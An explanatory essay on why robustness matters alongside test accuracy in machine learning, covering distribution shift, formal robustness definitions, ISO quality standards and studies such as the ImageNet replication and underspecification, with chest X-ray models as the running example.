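# Robustness as a quality of machine learning models beyond accuracy

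## What test accuracy measures and what it assumes

A machine learning model is a program that turns inputs into answers using a rule learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. Robustness means, roughly, that a model's performance holds up when conditions change. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, list robustness, together with safety, among six requirements in standards for trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy. Whether robustness deserves a place beside accuracy depends first on what an accuracy figure means and what must be true for it to apply outside the laboratory.

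### Training, loss and the test set

A model that reads chest X-rays, for example, takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each finding a radiologist might report, such as pneumonia. It computes these outputs using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer was on one example. For yes-or-no findings, the common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If an image does show pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

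The training program takes a small batch of labelled images, averages the loss, computes for every parameter which direction of change would lower that average, and moves each parameter slightly that way. Then it takes the next batch. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained chest X-ray models like this on 11,894 images, 32 at a time, and went through the whole set 100 times, which comes to roughly 37,000 adjustments. The quantity that falls during training is

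$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation. As Ben Braiek and Khomh explain, the average loss on the observed examples stands in for the loss one would expect over all possible inputs.

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Developers hold this data back because a model with millions of parameters can lower its training loss partly by memorising. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes training accuracy as an optimistically biased estimate of accuracy on new data.

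Most projects also hold back a validation set for choices that training does not make by itself, such as when to stop. Inácio and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on 2,974 validation images, and used a separate test set for the final score. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, put 80% of their data into training and 10% each into validation and testing, and they split it by patient. If they had split it by image, pictures of the same person could have landed in both the training and test sets, and a model could have scored higher by memorizing that person's ribcage.

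Test accuracy measures how often a model's predictions agree with the labels, including any labels that are wrong. The large public X-ray collections hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many for radiologists to label afresh, so their makers used software to extract findings from the written reports. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. When two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two collections, they agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. These figures can't be used as error rates for the whole collections, because the sample gave each of six labels equal weight and agreement was much higher on normal images, which are far more common than most diseases.

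### The assumption behind the number

A test score describes particular cases. What a hospital wants is a statement about patients who have not arrived yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, keep the two apart. The empirical error is the average over the evaluation data $D_e$ actually in hand:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

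The expected error is the average over the whole distribution behind those data:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the error. A distribution here is a mix of inputs and correct answers. It includes, for example, how often pneumonia occurs, what it looks like, and how many images come from the bedside. The deployment distribution is the mix that occurs where a model is used.

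Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, so the model must not be trained on them. The cases must be independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.), and there must be enough of them.

How much is enough is easy to work out. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the X-ray model answers 94% of 10,000 test cases correctly. The standard error, the typical distance between such a score and the true value, is

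$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94\times 0.06}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0024,$$

or about 0.24 percentage points. The true accuracy very probably lies between 93.5% and 94.5%. With 100 test cases the standard error would be ten times as large. Independence does real work in this sum. If the 10,000 images came from 1,000 patients, ten each, and the model always got a patient's ten images all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 1,000 separate pieces of evidence and the standard error would be about 0.75 points.

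The formula does not depend on the model's internals. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that if the test cases are independent draws from the target distribution, the error can be bounded for any model, learning algorithm and training set. A developer can therefore estimate how often a model is right without understanding why it works. The method became dominant in the field because it needs only this one assumption about how the data were collected.

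The assumption that training, test and deployment data come from the same distribution has two parts. For the score to be a fair estimate of performance in use, the test data must match the deployment data, wherever the training data came from. A match between training and test data gives developers a reason to expect a good score. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that when both sets come from the same distribution, every correlation in the training data will reappear at test time, so whatever the model learned from the training data remains useful. In ordinary practice, developers take both sets from one dataset and assume that deployment data resembles it.

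The standard error of 0.24 points covers only chance variation in sampling from that distribution, not a change in the distribution itself. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the model is right on 95% of images from patients who can stand and 85% of images from patients confined to bed, and that the test set has nine standing patients for every bedridden one. The overall accuracy is 94%. On a ward where half the patients are bedridden, the same model's accuracy is 90%.

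### Benchmarks

A benchmark turns the procedure into a public contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. They trace the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. In MNIST, a well-known benchmark, the task is to identify which digit from 0 to 9 a small handwritten image shows. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

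Contests make it hard to keep the evaluation data independent of the model. If a thousand teams try their models on the same test set and keep what scores well, the test set has helped to choose the winner. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that such reuse, on the face of it, invalidates the statistical guarantees. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the inference can remain valid, but the error bounds may widen considerably, so a reliable estimate needs more data. Benchmarks have worked better in practice than the theory suggests. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers who compared image benchmarks found that model rankings largely carried over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. Such a leaderboard is therefore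 better evidence of which of two models is stronger than of how often either will be right on another dataset.

### When the distributions differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. Inácio and colleagues write it as $P_S(X,Y)\neq P_T(X,Y)$, where $S$ is the source of the training data, $T$ is the target, $X$ is the images and $Y$ is the findings. Differences in scanners, imaging protocols, hospitals, labelling habits or patients can all cause a shift, which may not be visible to a person. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, using only the pixels. Averaged over the four collections, it was right more than 96% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

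A shift is a change in the data, and its effect on performance varies and has to be measured. One of Rafferty and Rajan's models, trained on images from Stanford Hospital, had an AUROC of 0.816 on held-out Stanford images, 0.613 on images from the US National Institutes of Health and 0.880 on images from a hospital in Spain. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In most of their pairings of training and test data, scores fell. Inácio and colleagues trained eight models on adults only and tested them on adults and children, and all eight did worse on the children. Among the models whose pretrained part was frozen, the one with the best adult score reached 92.3% on adults and 79.2% on children. Since the adult and child images came from different datasets, some of that gap may be due to equipment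 rather than age.

Conditions can change for the X-ray model in four ways. Images may be noisy because a patient moved or a low radiation dose made the picture grainy. The training labels may be corrupted by an error-prone labelling program or deliberate tampering, which can cause trouble even if the patients in deployment are exactly the expected ones. The patient population may change after installation, as a district ages or an infection spreads. Or the hospital may buy a type of scanner, or admit a patient with a type of disease, that is entirely absent from the training data. Several of these can happen at once, and researchers have begun to test for that. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) examines chest X-ray classifiers under changes in scanner, changes in patient demographics and combinations of shifts.

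### Language models and agents

Developers now build most large models in stages. In pretraining, a language model receives text, mostly from the web, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, here the token that actually came next, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. For a language model, developers may train on good answers to questions or reward responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

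X-ray models go through similar stages. RAD-DINO, one of the models that Inácio and colleagues tested, has about 87 million parameters. Its makers set them by pretraining on large collections of chest X-rays, without using the accompanying reports. In the lightest form of adaptation, Inácio's team froze all of these parameters and trained only a final layer of about 3,800 parameters to name the findings.

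An agent is a model, usually a language model, that runs in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task, and the model outputs a command, such as one to search the web or run a piece of code. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

The assumptions behind a test score are harder to check for general-purpose models and agents. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that when a model's training data is much of the internet, evaluators don't know what it contained, and a weaker model may score higher because its training included more material like the test. The essay proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. A general-purpose model also has no single deployment distribution, since people can ask it nearly anything. With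 agents, later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs, so the steps within a task are not independent draws. An evaluator who watches 100 tasks of 50 steps each therefore has a sample of 100 tasks, not 5,000 independent steps.

### Quality attributes

Software engineers have long judged products by more than whether they give the right output. The InformIT textbook chapter *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture* distinguishes functional requirements, which state what a system must do, from quality attribute requirements, which qualify them by stating, for instance, how fast the system must do it or how resilient it must be to erroneous input. Two programs may both compute a payroll correctly, even though one takes all night or lets unauthorized people read the salaries.

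arc42's *SEI Quality Model* quotes Bass, Clements and Kazman's definition of a quality attribute as a "measurable or testable property of a system" that indicates how well the system meets its stakeholders' needs "beyond the basic function". By this definition, accuracy is part of the X-ray model's basic function, and quality attributes are additional to it. ISO (2023), the international standard for software quality, instead counts accuracy as a quality. It lists nine quality characteristics, among them reliability, security, safety and functional suitability, the last of which includes functional correctness, the capability to provide accurate results.

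Both require something measurable. "The model must return a result within ten seconds when twenty radiologists use it at once" is a requirement because it specifies a quantity, a limit and the circumstances in which the limit applies, whereas "the model must be fast" is not yet one.

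## What it means for a model to be robust

A requirement that a model be robust is incomplete unless it specifies what has to stay the same, what may change, and how much change is acceptable. Researchers have filled in these details in different ways. Some mean that a model keeps working when its parameters are slightly off, others that it withstands inputs altered by an attacker, and others that it copes with poor lighting. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion was ill-defined. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), different communities' understandings of the word have little in common. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, report that some people in computer vision have used the word to mean accuracy on a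 held-out test set.

### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, proposed a definition broad enough to cover most of these uses. The target is what must stay stable, and the modifier is what gets disturbed. The domain is the range of disturbances considered, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ on a domain $D$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

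$$d\big(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target. For the X-ray model, the target might be accuracy, the modifier the scanner, the domain the three types of scanner the hospital owns, and the tolerance two percentage points. The claim would then be that moving all imaging to any one of the three scanners would change accuracy by at most two points.

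The notation $do(M=m)$ comes from the study of causation. It means that someone sets $M$ to the value $m$ and leaves alone everything that $M$ does not influence. This differs from looking at cases where $M$ happened to equal $m$. In the invented example used earlier, the X-ray model was right on 95% of images from standing patients and 85% of images from bedridden ones, which came to 94% when nine patients in ten could stand. Suppose that staff use a fixed scanner for everyone who can stand and a portable one at the bedside. Comparing the existing images would suggest that the portable scanner costs ten points of accuracy. But the patients differ as well as the scanners. If the model would still be right on 93% of standing patients when staff imaged them with the portable scanner, then accuracy under $do(\text{scanner}=\text{portable})$ is

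$$0.9\times 93\%+0.1\times 85\%=92.2\%.$$

The drop is 1.8 points, which is within the tolerance. Most of the ten-point gap came from differences in how ill the patients were. Freiesleben and Grote require only that the target would stay stable if someone carried out the intervention, so the claim can be true even if nobody does. An evaluator still needs some way to find out whether the target would stay stable.

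Because the condition covers every $m$ in the domain, a single bad scanner violates it, however rarely the hospital uses that scanner. A model is therefore either robust or not under this definition. To measure robustness by degree, one can report the largest change anywhere in the domain, which is also the smallest tolerance the model would meet. Widening the domain can raise this number but never lower it, so two models tested on different domains are hard to compare. A model is trivially robust to disturbances that have no effect on the target, such as repainting the waiting room.

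Freiesleben and Grote leave the tolerance and the measure of distance to the user. They point out that a model that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter tolerance than one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. An ordinary distance counts improvement as instability. For example, Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford-trained model would fail a tolerance of 0.05 because its AUROC was 0.064 higher on the Spanish images than on the Stanford ones. Most users care only about losses, so they can replace the distance with the performance drop, which is performance under normal conditions minus performance under the disturbance.

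The target can also be something other than performance, such as the model's individual answers. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) calls a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, meaning for all inputs close enough to it. In the four-part scheme, the target is the answer, the modifier is the input and the tolerance is zero. The definition doesn't fix the domain, since the neighbourhood can be as small as one likes. If closeness means ordinary distance between pixel values, the classification of every image is robust unless the image lies exactly on the border between two answers. A hospital using this definition would have to add a minimum size for the neighbourhood.

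### Changes to the training data

Much current usage follows the four-part pattern but fixes the modifier. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes robustness as performance that stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to a trained model's inputs. Freiesleben and Grote define the modifier more broadly, as anything in the process of building and using a model, provided it comes before the target.

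That makes room for poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. Freiesleben and Grote mention poisoning in a footnote and set it aside, because they are concerned with changes in deployment, but their definition covers it as it stands. Write $A(S)$ for the model that a training method $A$ produces from a dataset $S$. If accuracy is the target and the training data are the modifier, robustness to poisoning means that

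$$\text{acc}(A(S))-\text{acc}(A(S'))\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S'\in D,$$

where $D$ might contain all datasets that differ from $S$ in at most $k$ examples. Setting the training data to $S'$ means training again from the start, so this is a claim about a training method. A finished model has fixed parameters, and tampering with its old training files does nothing to it.

The "for every" requirement is harder to verify here than with scanners. Inácio and colleagues trained on 11,894 images, so corrupting 1% means corrupting 119. There are more than $10^{280}$ ways to choose those 119 images, and testing each one takes a complete training run. An evaluator who tries twenty of them may find a failure, but if the model passes all twenty, that is little evidence about the rest.

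ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, describes a test that changes the training data, as poisoning does, but much more mildly. The evaluator makes new training sets by drawing at random from the original, so that some examples repeat and others are left out, then trains a model on each set and measures how much performance varies. This shows how sensitive the training method is to which examples happen to be sampled. A method can do well on this test and still be easy to poison, because an attacker chooses the most harmful changes rather than random ones.

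A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. It may not affect accuracy on ordinary images at all, so robustness to backdoors has to be measured by accuracy on images that carry the trigger.

The table gives one invented requirement for the X-ray model for each of four kinds of disturbance.

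| Disturbance | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Accuracy | Pixels of the image | Graininess up to that of a half-dose scan | 2 points |
| Poisoning | Accuracy after training | Training labels | Any 119 of 11,894 labels changed | 1 point |
| Drift | Accuracy | Mix of patients | Between 10% and 50% bedridden | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy | Age of patients | Children, for a model trained on adults | 3 points |

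The invented model meets the drift requirement because its accuracy falls by only four points when half the patients are bedridden. The model from Inácio's study that was trained on adults and did about 13 points worse on children would probably fail the last requirement.

### The definition in the AI quality standard

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general software quality standard to AI systems. The edition now in force defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" (ISO, 2023). The preceding draft used "level of performance" instead of "level of functional correctness" (ISO, 2022). That was less clear, because researchers use "performance" for accuracy, running time and sometimes robustness itself, as Tocchetti and colleagues found.

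ISO leaves the modifier and domain open. It gives examples of circumstances, including unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs and external interference, but sets no limit on them and no tolerance. The draft second edition has the same definition. Voting on that draft closed in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* lists a final draft that will replace the 2023 text.

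Both editions place robustness under reliability, which makes the wording odder. According to *Reliability*, the general software standard defines reliability as the degree to which a system performs specified functions "under specified conditions for a specified period of time". Robustness is therefore defined over wider conditions than reliability, even though it is part of reliability. Adding "specified conditions" to the definition of robustness would remove the mismatch and supply the missing domain.

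A model can maintain its level of correctness and still make mistakes. For example, a model that is right 94% of the time has maintained its level if it is also right 94% of the time on noisy images. Requiring a model to maintain its level is therefore consistent with ISO's note that machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances.

No useful model can maintain its performance everywhere. For any trained model that answers yes or no, we can imagine a setting where the images are the same but the right answer is always the opposite of the model's, so its accuracy is zero. Freiesleben and Grote reject universal domains because performance always drops under some deployment distribution, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorems. According to the best known of these theorems, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training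 data if every possible labelling of those inputs counts equally. For example, three new images with two possible answers each have eight possible labellings. Whatever the model answers, one labelling agrees with it on all three images, three agree on two, three agree on one and one agrees on none. The average is 1.5 correct answers out of three, the same as expected from random guessing.

A model can pass only if its normal accuracy is zero or below the tolerance, because its accuracy then cannot drop too far. This doesn't count against testing robustness, since no hospital will ever encounter most of these labellings. The theorems rule out robustness without a stated domain, but they don't rule out robustness over realistic conditions.

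### Inside and outside the intended domain

In the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, ISO keeps the phrase "any circumstances" but treats it as a general goal that covers several more specific properties. ISO distinguishes these properties using the system's intended domain, the region of possible inputs the system is meant to process. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that region, and out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it. (Freiesleben and Grote use "domain" differently, to mean the range of disturbances.)

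ISO's running example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Its domain includes speech with a poor microphone, background voices or rare technical words borrowed from English, but not Austrian German. Its makers can test it on Austrian speakers to let users know what to expect, without committing to support Austrian German. If the makers of the X-ray model intended it for adults, a grainy image of an adult would be in-domain and an image of a child would be out-of-distribution.

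The draft's category of out-of-distribution robustness also covers familiar inputs that come in different proportions. If the developers measured performance on equal numbers of men and women, but four in five speakers turn out to be men, ISO counts the result as out-of-distribution robustness, even though every recording resembles the training data. The category is therefore wider than robustness to out-of-distribution inputs, if that term means kinds of input that the training data did not represent. The draft is also inconsistent about the boundary, because it describes robustness to distribution shift in its clause on in-domain assessment.

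Another difficulty is that the organisation being assessed defines the intended domain. It could leave out bedridden patients and improve its in-domain results without changing the model. The draft requires the organisation to document the domain, so a buyer can at least see what it left out.

Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar position in the context of regulation. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that assessors must decide "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" for each use. These two questions correspond to Freiesleben and Grote's target and modifier. The second question also covers the domain, and the assessor sets the tolerance according to risk.

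### Neighbouring concepts

Listing robustness as a separate quality is useful only if it differs from what the field already measures. Freiesleben and Grote argue that it does not reduce to generalisation, extrapolation or uncertainty.

Ordinary generalisation means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, which test accuracy estimates. Because it involves no distribution shift, it can't guarantee that performance stays stable when the distribution does shift. Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Their formula doesn't make it necessary, however, because a model that is right 55% of the time under every condition in the domain is robust even with a tolerance of zero. The reason they give is a weaker claim and easier to accept. They say there is little point in examining the robustness of a model that already performs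 badly.

They also describe a model that does well on its test set but worse on fresh data from a similar setting, because the original sample was unrepresentative. They classify this as a lack of robustness to the sampling of the test data. On that reading, ordinary generalisation is close to being one kind of robustness, so the two concepts are less independent than the argument suggests, though robustness is still broader.

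Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder to separate from robustness, since it does concern performance under shift. Freiesleben and Grote object that people who use the term rarely specify which distribution the model should generalise to or how large a drop is acceptable. They add that it concerns only performance and is not a causal concept. Much usage does omit these details, but they are easy to supply. If a developer writes "at most three points lower on children than on adults", whether to call the result generalisation or robustness is mostly a matter of taste. The case for a separate concept rests on robustness's other targets, such as explanations, its other modifiers, such as training data, and the difference between intervening and observing.

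Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data. A model trained on inputs from 0 to 5 interpolates at 3 and extrapolates at 10. The two are much harder to tell apart for images, because there are several ways to define the region that a set of examples covers. Freiesleben and Grote's main argument is that extrapolation, unlike robustness, assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

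An invented case shows how this probability can change without a single unfamiliar image. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a patient with the shadow has it is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.80}{0.10\times 0.80+0.90\times 0.10}\approx 47\%.$$

During an outbreak in which 30% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 77% chance of having it. The shadow looks the same as before, but a model that learned to answer "probably not" now gives the wrong advice. A developer can ask whether the model's accuracy is robust to this change even though the change requires no extrapolation, so the argument for keeping the concepts separate succeeds on this point.

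Uncertainty estimates express how sure one can be of an answer or a score. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish them from robustness mainly by how each treats unlikely cases. An uncertainty estimate weights each possibility by its probability, whereas robustness treats every disturbance in the domain equally. Suppose one scanner produces 1% of a hospital's images, and the model's accuracy drops by 30 points on those images but doesn't drop on any others. The expected drop is only 0.3 points, but the model is not robust across scanners at a tolerance of five points.

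Some robustness research looks beyond the worst case. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) starts from the probability that a model gives a randomly disturbed input the same label as the original. Its measure of robustness can either average these probabilities or, more strictly, count only inputs whose label is certain to stay the same. ISO's draft includes a test that a model passes if the estimated probability of a violation is low enough. Worst-case treatment is therefore part of Freiesleben and Grote's definition and suits high-stakes uses, but it does not separate all robustness research from uncertainty.

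Robustness is different from certainty, because a model can be certain and wrong. ISO's draft suggests using Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's output probabilities are, as an indicator of robustness, with lower entropy suggesting a more robust model. An output of 0.5 for pneumonia has an entropy of 1 bit, and an output of 0.99 has about 0.08 bits. By this measure, a model that returned 0.99 for every grainy image, healthy or not, would appear highly robust. Freiesleben and Grote cite a real case in which barely visible noise led a model to classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Low entropy is evidence of robustness only if someone has checked that confident answers tend to be right under the disturbance in question.

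The ISO quality standard separates robustness from both adaptability and security, though Freiesleben and Grote do not make the same argument for these two. ISO places functional adaptability, the ability of a system to adapt itself to a changing environment, under functional suitability. An adaptable system maintains its performance by changing, for example by switching to another model when conditions call for it, whereas a robust model does so without changing. How sharp this contrast is depends on what counts as the system. If the target is the accuracy of the hospital's whole service, including the people who retrain the model every month, the service can be robust to a shift even if the model alone is not. A claim of robustness should therefore state whether the model's parameters stay fixed. ISO also warns that more adaptability is not always better, since a system that learns from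 its own earlier decisions can reinforce its mistakes.

Security and robustness overlap, but neither is a subset of the other. The draft second edition puts resistance under security and robustness under reliability, as iTeh Standards' sample shows, but ISO's list of circumstances that robustness covers includes adversarial inputs. A poisoned dataset is a problem for both. An X-ray blurred by a patient's cough is a robustness problem with no attacker, while the theft of patient records is a security problem that doesn't change the model's accuracy.

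### Hard cases

A model that answers "no pneumonia" to every image is useless, but noise never changes its output. Tibo and colleagues postulate that such a constant model is always maximally robust, because they regard robustness and accuracy as separate objectives. Their measures take the model's answers as the target. If the target is accuracy instead, the result depends on the modifier, and the model is perfectly robust to noise but very fragile under a change in the patient mix. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the model is right 95% of the time, however noisy the images are. If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, its accuracy falls to 70%.

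It seems cleaner to follow Tibo and colleagues and make a minimum accuracy a separate requirement than to write it into the definition of robustness. Without that minimum, a developer who trained for stability alone could achieve it with a model that ignores its input, and a buyer who saw only a robustness score would not notice. This is an argument against replacing accuracy with robustness, but not against measuring both.

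A second difficulty is that a model can count as more robust even though it is less accurate in every condition. For example, one model may fall from 99% to 90% accuracy under a disturbance and another from 82% to 81%. At a tolerance of two points, only the second model is robust, and it is also more robust by a wide margin under ISO's rule that a lower drop means a more robust system. Yet it makes more mistakes both with and without the disturbance. If a share $p$ of cases is disturbed, the accuracies are $99-9p$ and $82-p$ percent, so the first model is more accurate for every $p$, with a lead that shrinks from 17 points when $p=0$ to 9 when $p=1$.

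The drop still matters to whoever uses the stronger model. Its errors go from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100, while those of the weaker model go from 18 to 19. A hospital that had planned its second readings around one error in a hundred would face ten times as many. Accuracy under the disturbance matters more for choosing between these two models, because it shows how often patients will get a wrong answer, but the drop shows how far the hospital can rely on a test score when planning. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy both with and without the disturbance, not just the difference.

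Stability can also be a fault. If a patient recovers and has a second X-ray, the image has changed and the model's answer ought to change with it. Tibo and colleagues deal with this by asking how often a disturbance preserves the right answer. Let a model have accuracy $a$, let the disturbance change the right answer in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and let it change the model's answer in a share $\delta$. Then

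$$\text{accuracy after the disturbance}\;\ge\; a-\varepsilon-\delta.$$

A correct prediction stays correct if neither the right answer nor the model's answer changes, and at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ of cases fail that condition. For example, if a model is 94% accurate, and mild noise obscures the true finding in 1% of images and changes the model's answer in 3%, its accuracy is still at least 90%.

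Now suppose that the disturbance changes the right answer in 20% of cases. A model that never changes its answer is guaranteed an accuracy of only 74%. A model whose yes-or-no answer flips in exactly the cases where the right answer flips keeps its full 94%, even though it is far less stable and the formula guarantees it only 54%. The goal in this case should be stable accuracy rather than stable answers. ISO's draft allows for this by letting the assessor specify whether the output should stay the same or change within limits. For a program that judges the mood of a text, one of the draft's examples is to add a positive phrase and check that confidence in a positive mood rises, or at least does not fall much.

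The same logic applies to explanations. Freiesleben and Grote mention research on saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. The research found that some maps barely depended on the model they were supposed to explain, so their robustness to changes in the model was a flaw.

Sometimes the right answer changes while the input stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and loss of smell. By the end of 2022, these symptoms were less typical of the variants in circulation. If the model is a fixed rule that receives only the symptoms, it gives the same answer for the same symptoms in both years. Its answers are stable, but wherever the correct diagnosis has changed, the model is wrong in at least one of those years. Better training on the 2020 data would not help. The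 model needs either a change to its rule or another input, such as the date or the variant, with data from which to learn how that input affects the diagnosis.

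## The case that accuracy is not enough

The argument for judging models by robustness as well as accuracy has four premises:

1. The quality of a model is how well it serves its use.
2. Test accuracy estimates performance on one distribution.
3. The conditions of use depart from that distribution.
4. Models with equal test accuracy can perform differently when they do.

If all four hold, a buyer who compares models by test accuracy alone can choose the wrong one.

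The first premise is close to a definition, and the second follows from how a test set works. The conclusion needs one more step, because the fourth premise only establishes ties. Choosing by accuracy gives the wrong model when the one that copes worse with the change scores slightly higher on the test set. The invented X-ray model used earlier was right on 95% of standing patients and 85% of bedridden ones, or 94% of its test set. Suppose a rival is right on 94% and 91%, which puts it second on the same test set with 93.7%. On a ward where half the patients are bedridden, the rival is right 92.5% of the time and the first model only 90%.

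That shows a wrong ranking is possible. How much it matters depends on how far real conditions depart from test sets, and on how much real models with similar scores differ.

### Copying a test set

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was a leading test of image recognition for much of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took photos from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave crowdworkers the same labelling instructions. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

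The team split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be the error on the old test set and $L_D$ the expected error on the distribution behind it, with primes for the new set:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The drop in accuracy on the new test sets could come from researchers repeatedly tuning models against the same old test images, from a difference between the old and new distributions, or from sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is very unlikely to exceed two points. If tuning explained the drop, newer models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of it, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. That leaves the difference between the two distributions.

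In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of this difference to how Recht's team selected images for the new set. The team had tried to match the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who accept that a picture shows its category. A handful of workers per image gives only a rough estimate of that share, and images selected this way tend to be harder than their estimates suggest. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points.

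The models were therefore less brittle than the original drop suggested, but the correction changes little for the third premise. Accuracy fell by more than ten points when a careful team tried to copy a distribution and unknowingly produced a harder one, and hospitals don't even try to match their patients to a test set.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known support for the fourth premise in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model a developer gets then depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

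D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For instance, two invented pairs, $\beta=0.4$ with $D=5$ and $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$, both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair they got depended on the value of $D$ at which they started the fitting.

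They found the same problem in real data. Using the UK Biobank, a large medical database, they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the choice of which one represents the group hardly affects test accuracy. The models were trained on a mostly British population and did about equally well on British test data, but their errors varied far more from model to model on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' errors on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

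The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All of them scored close to 75.9%, but their performance varied when the data shifted. Because the copies failed in different ways, the more likely explanation is that the training data and the test score didn't determine how a model would perform on shifted data. If they had all failed in the same way, the cause could have been training data that taught them the wrong thing.

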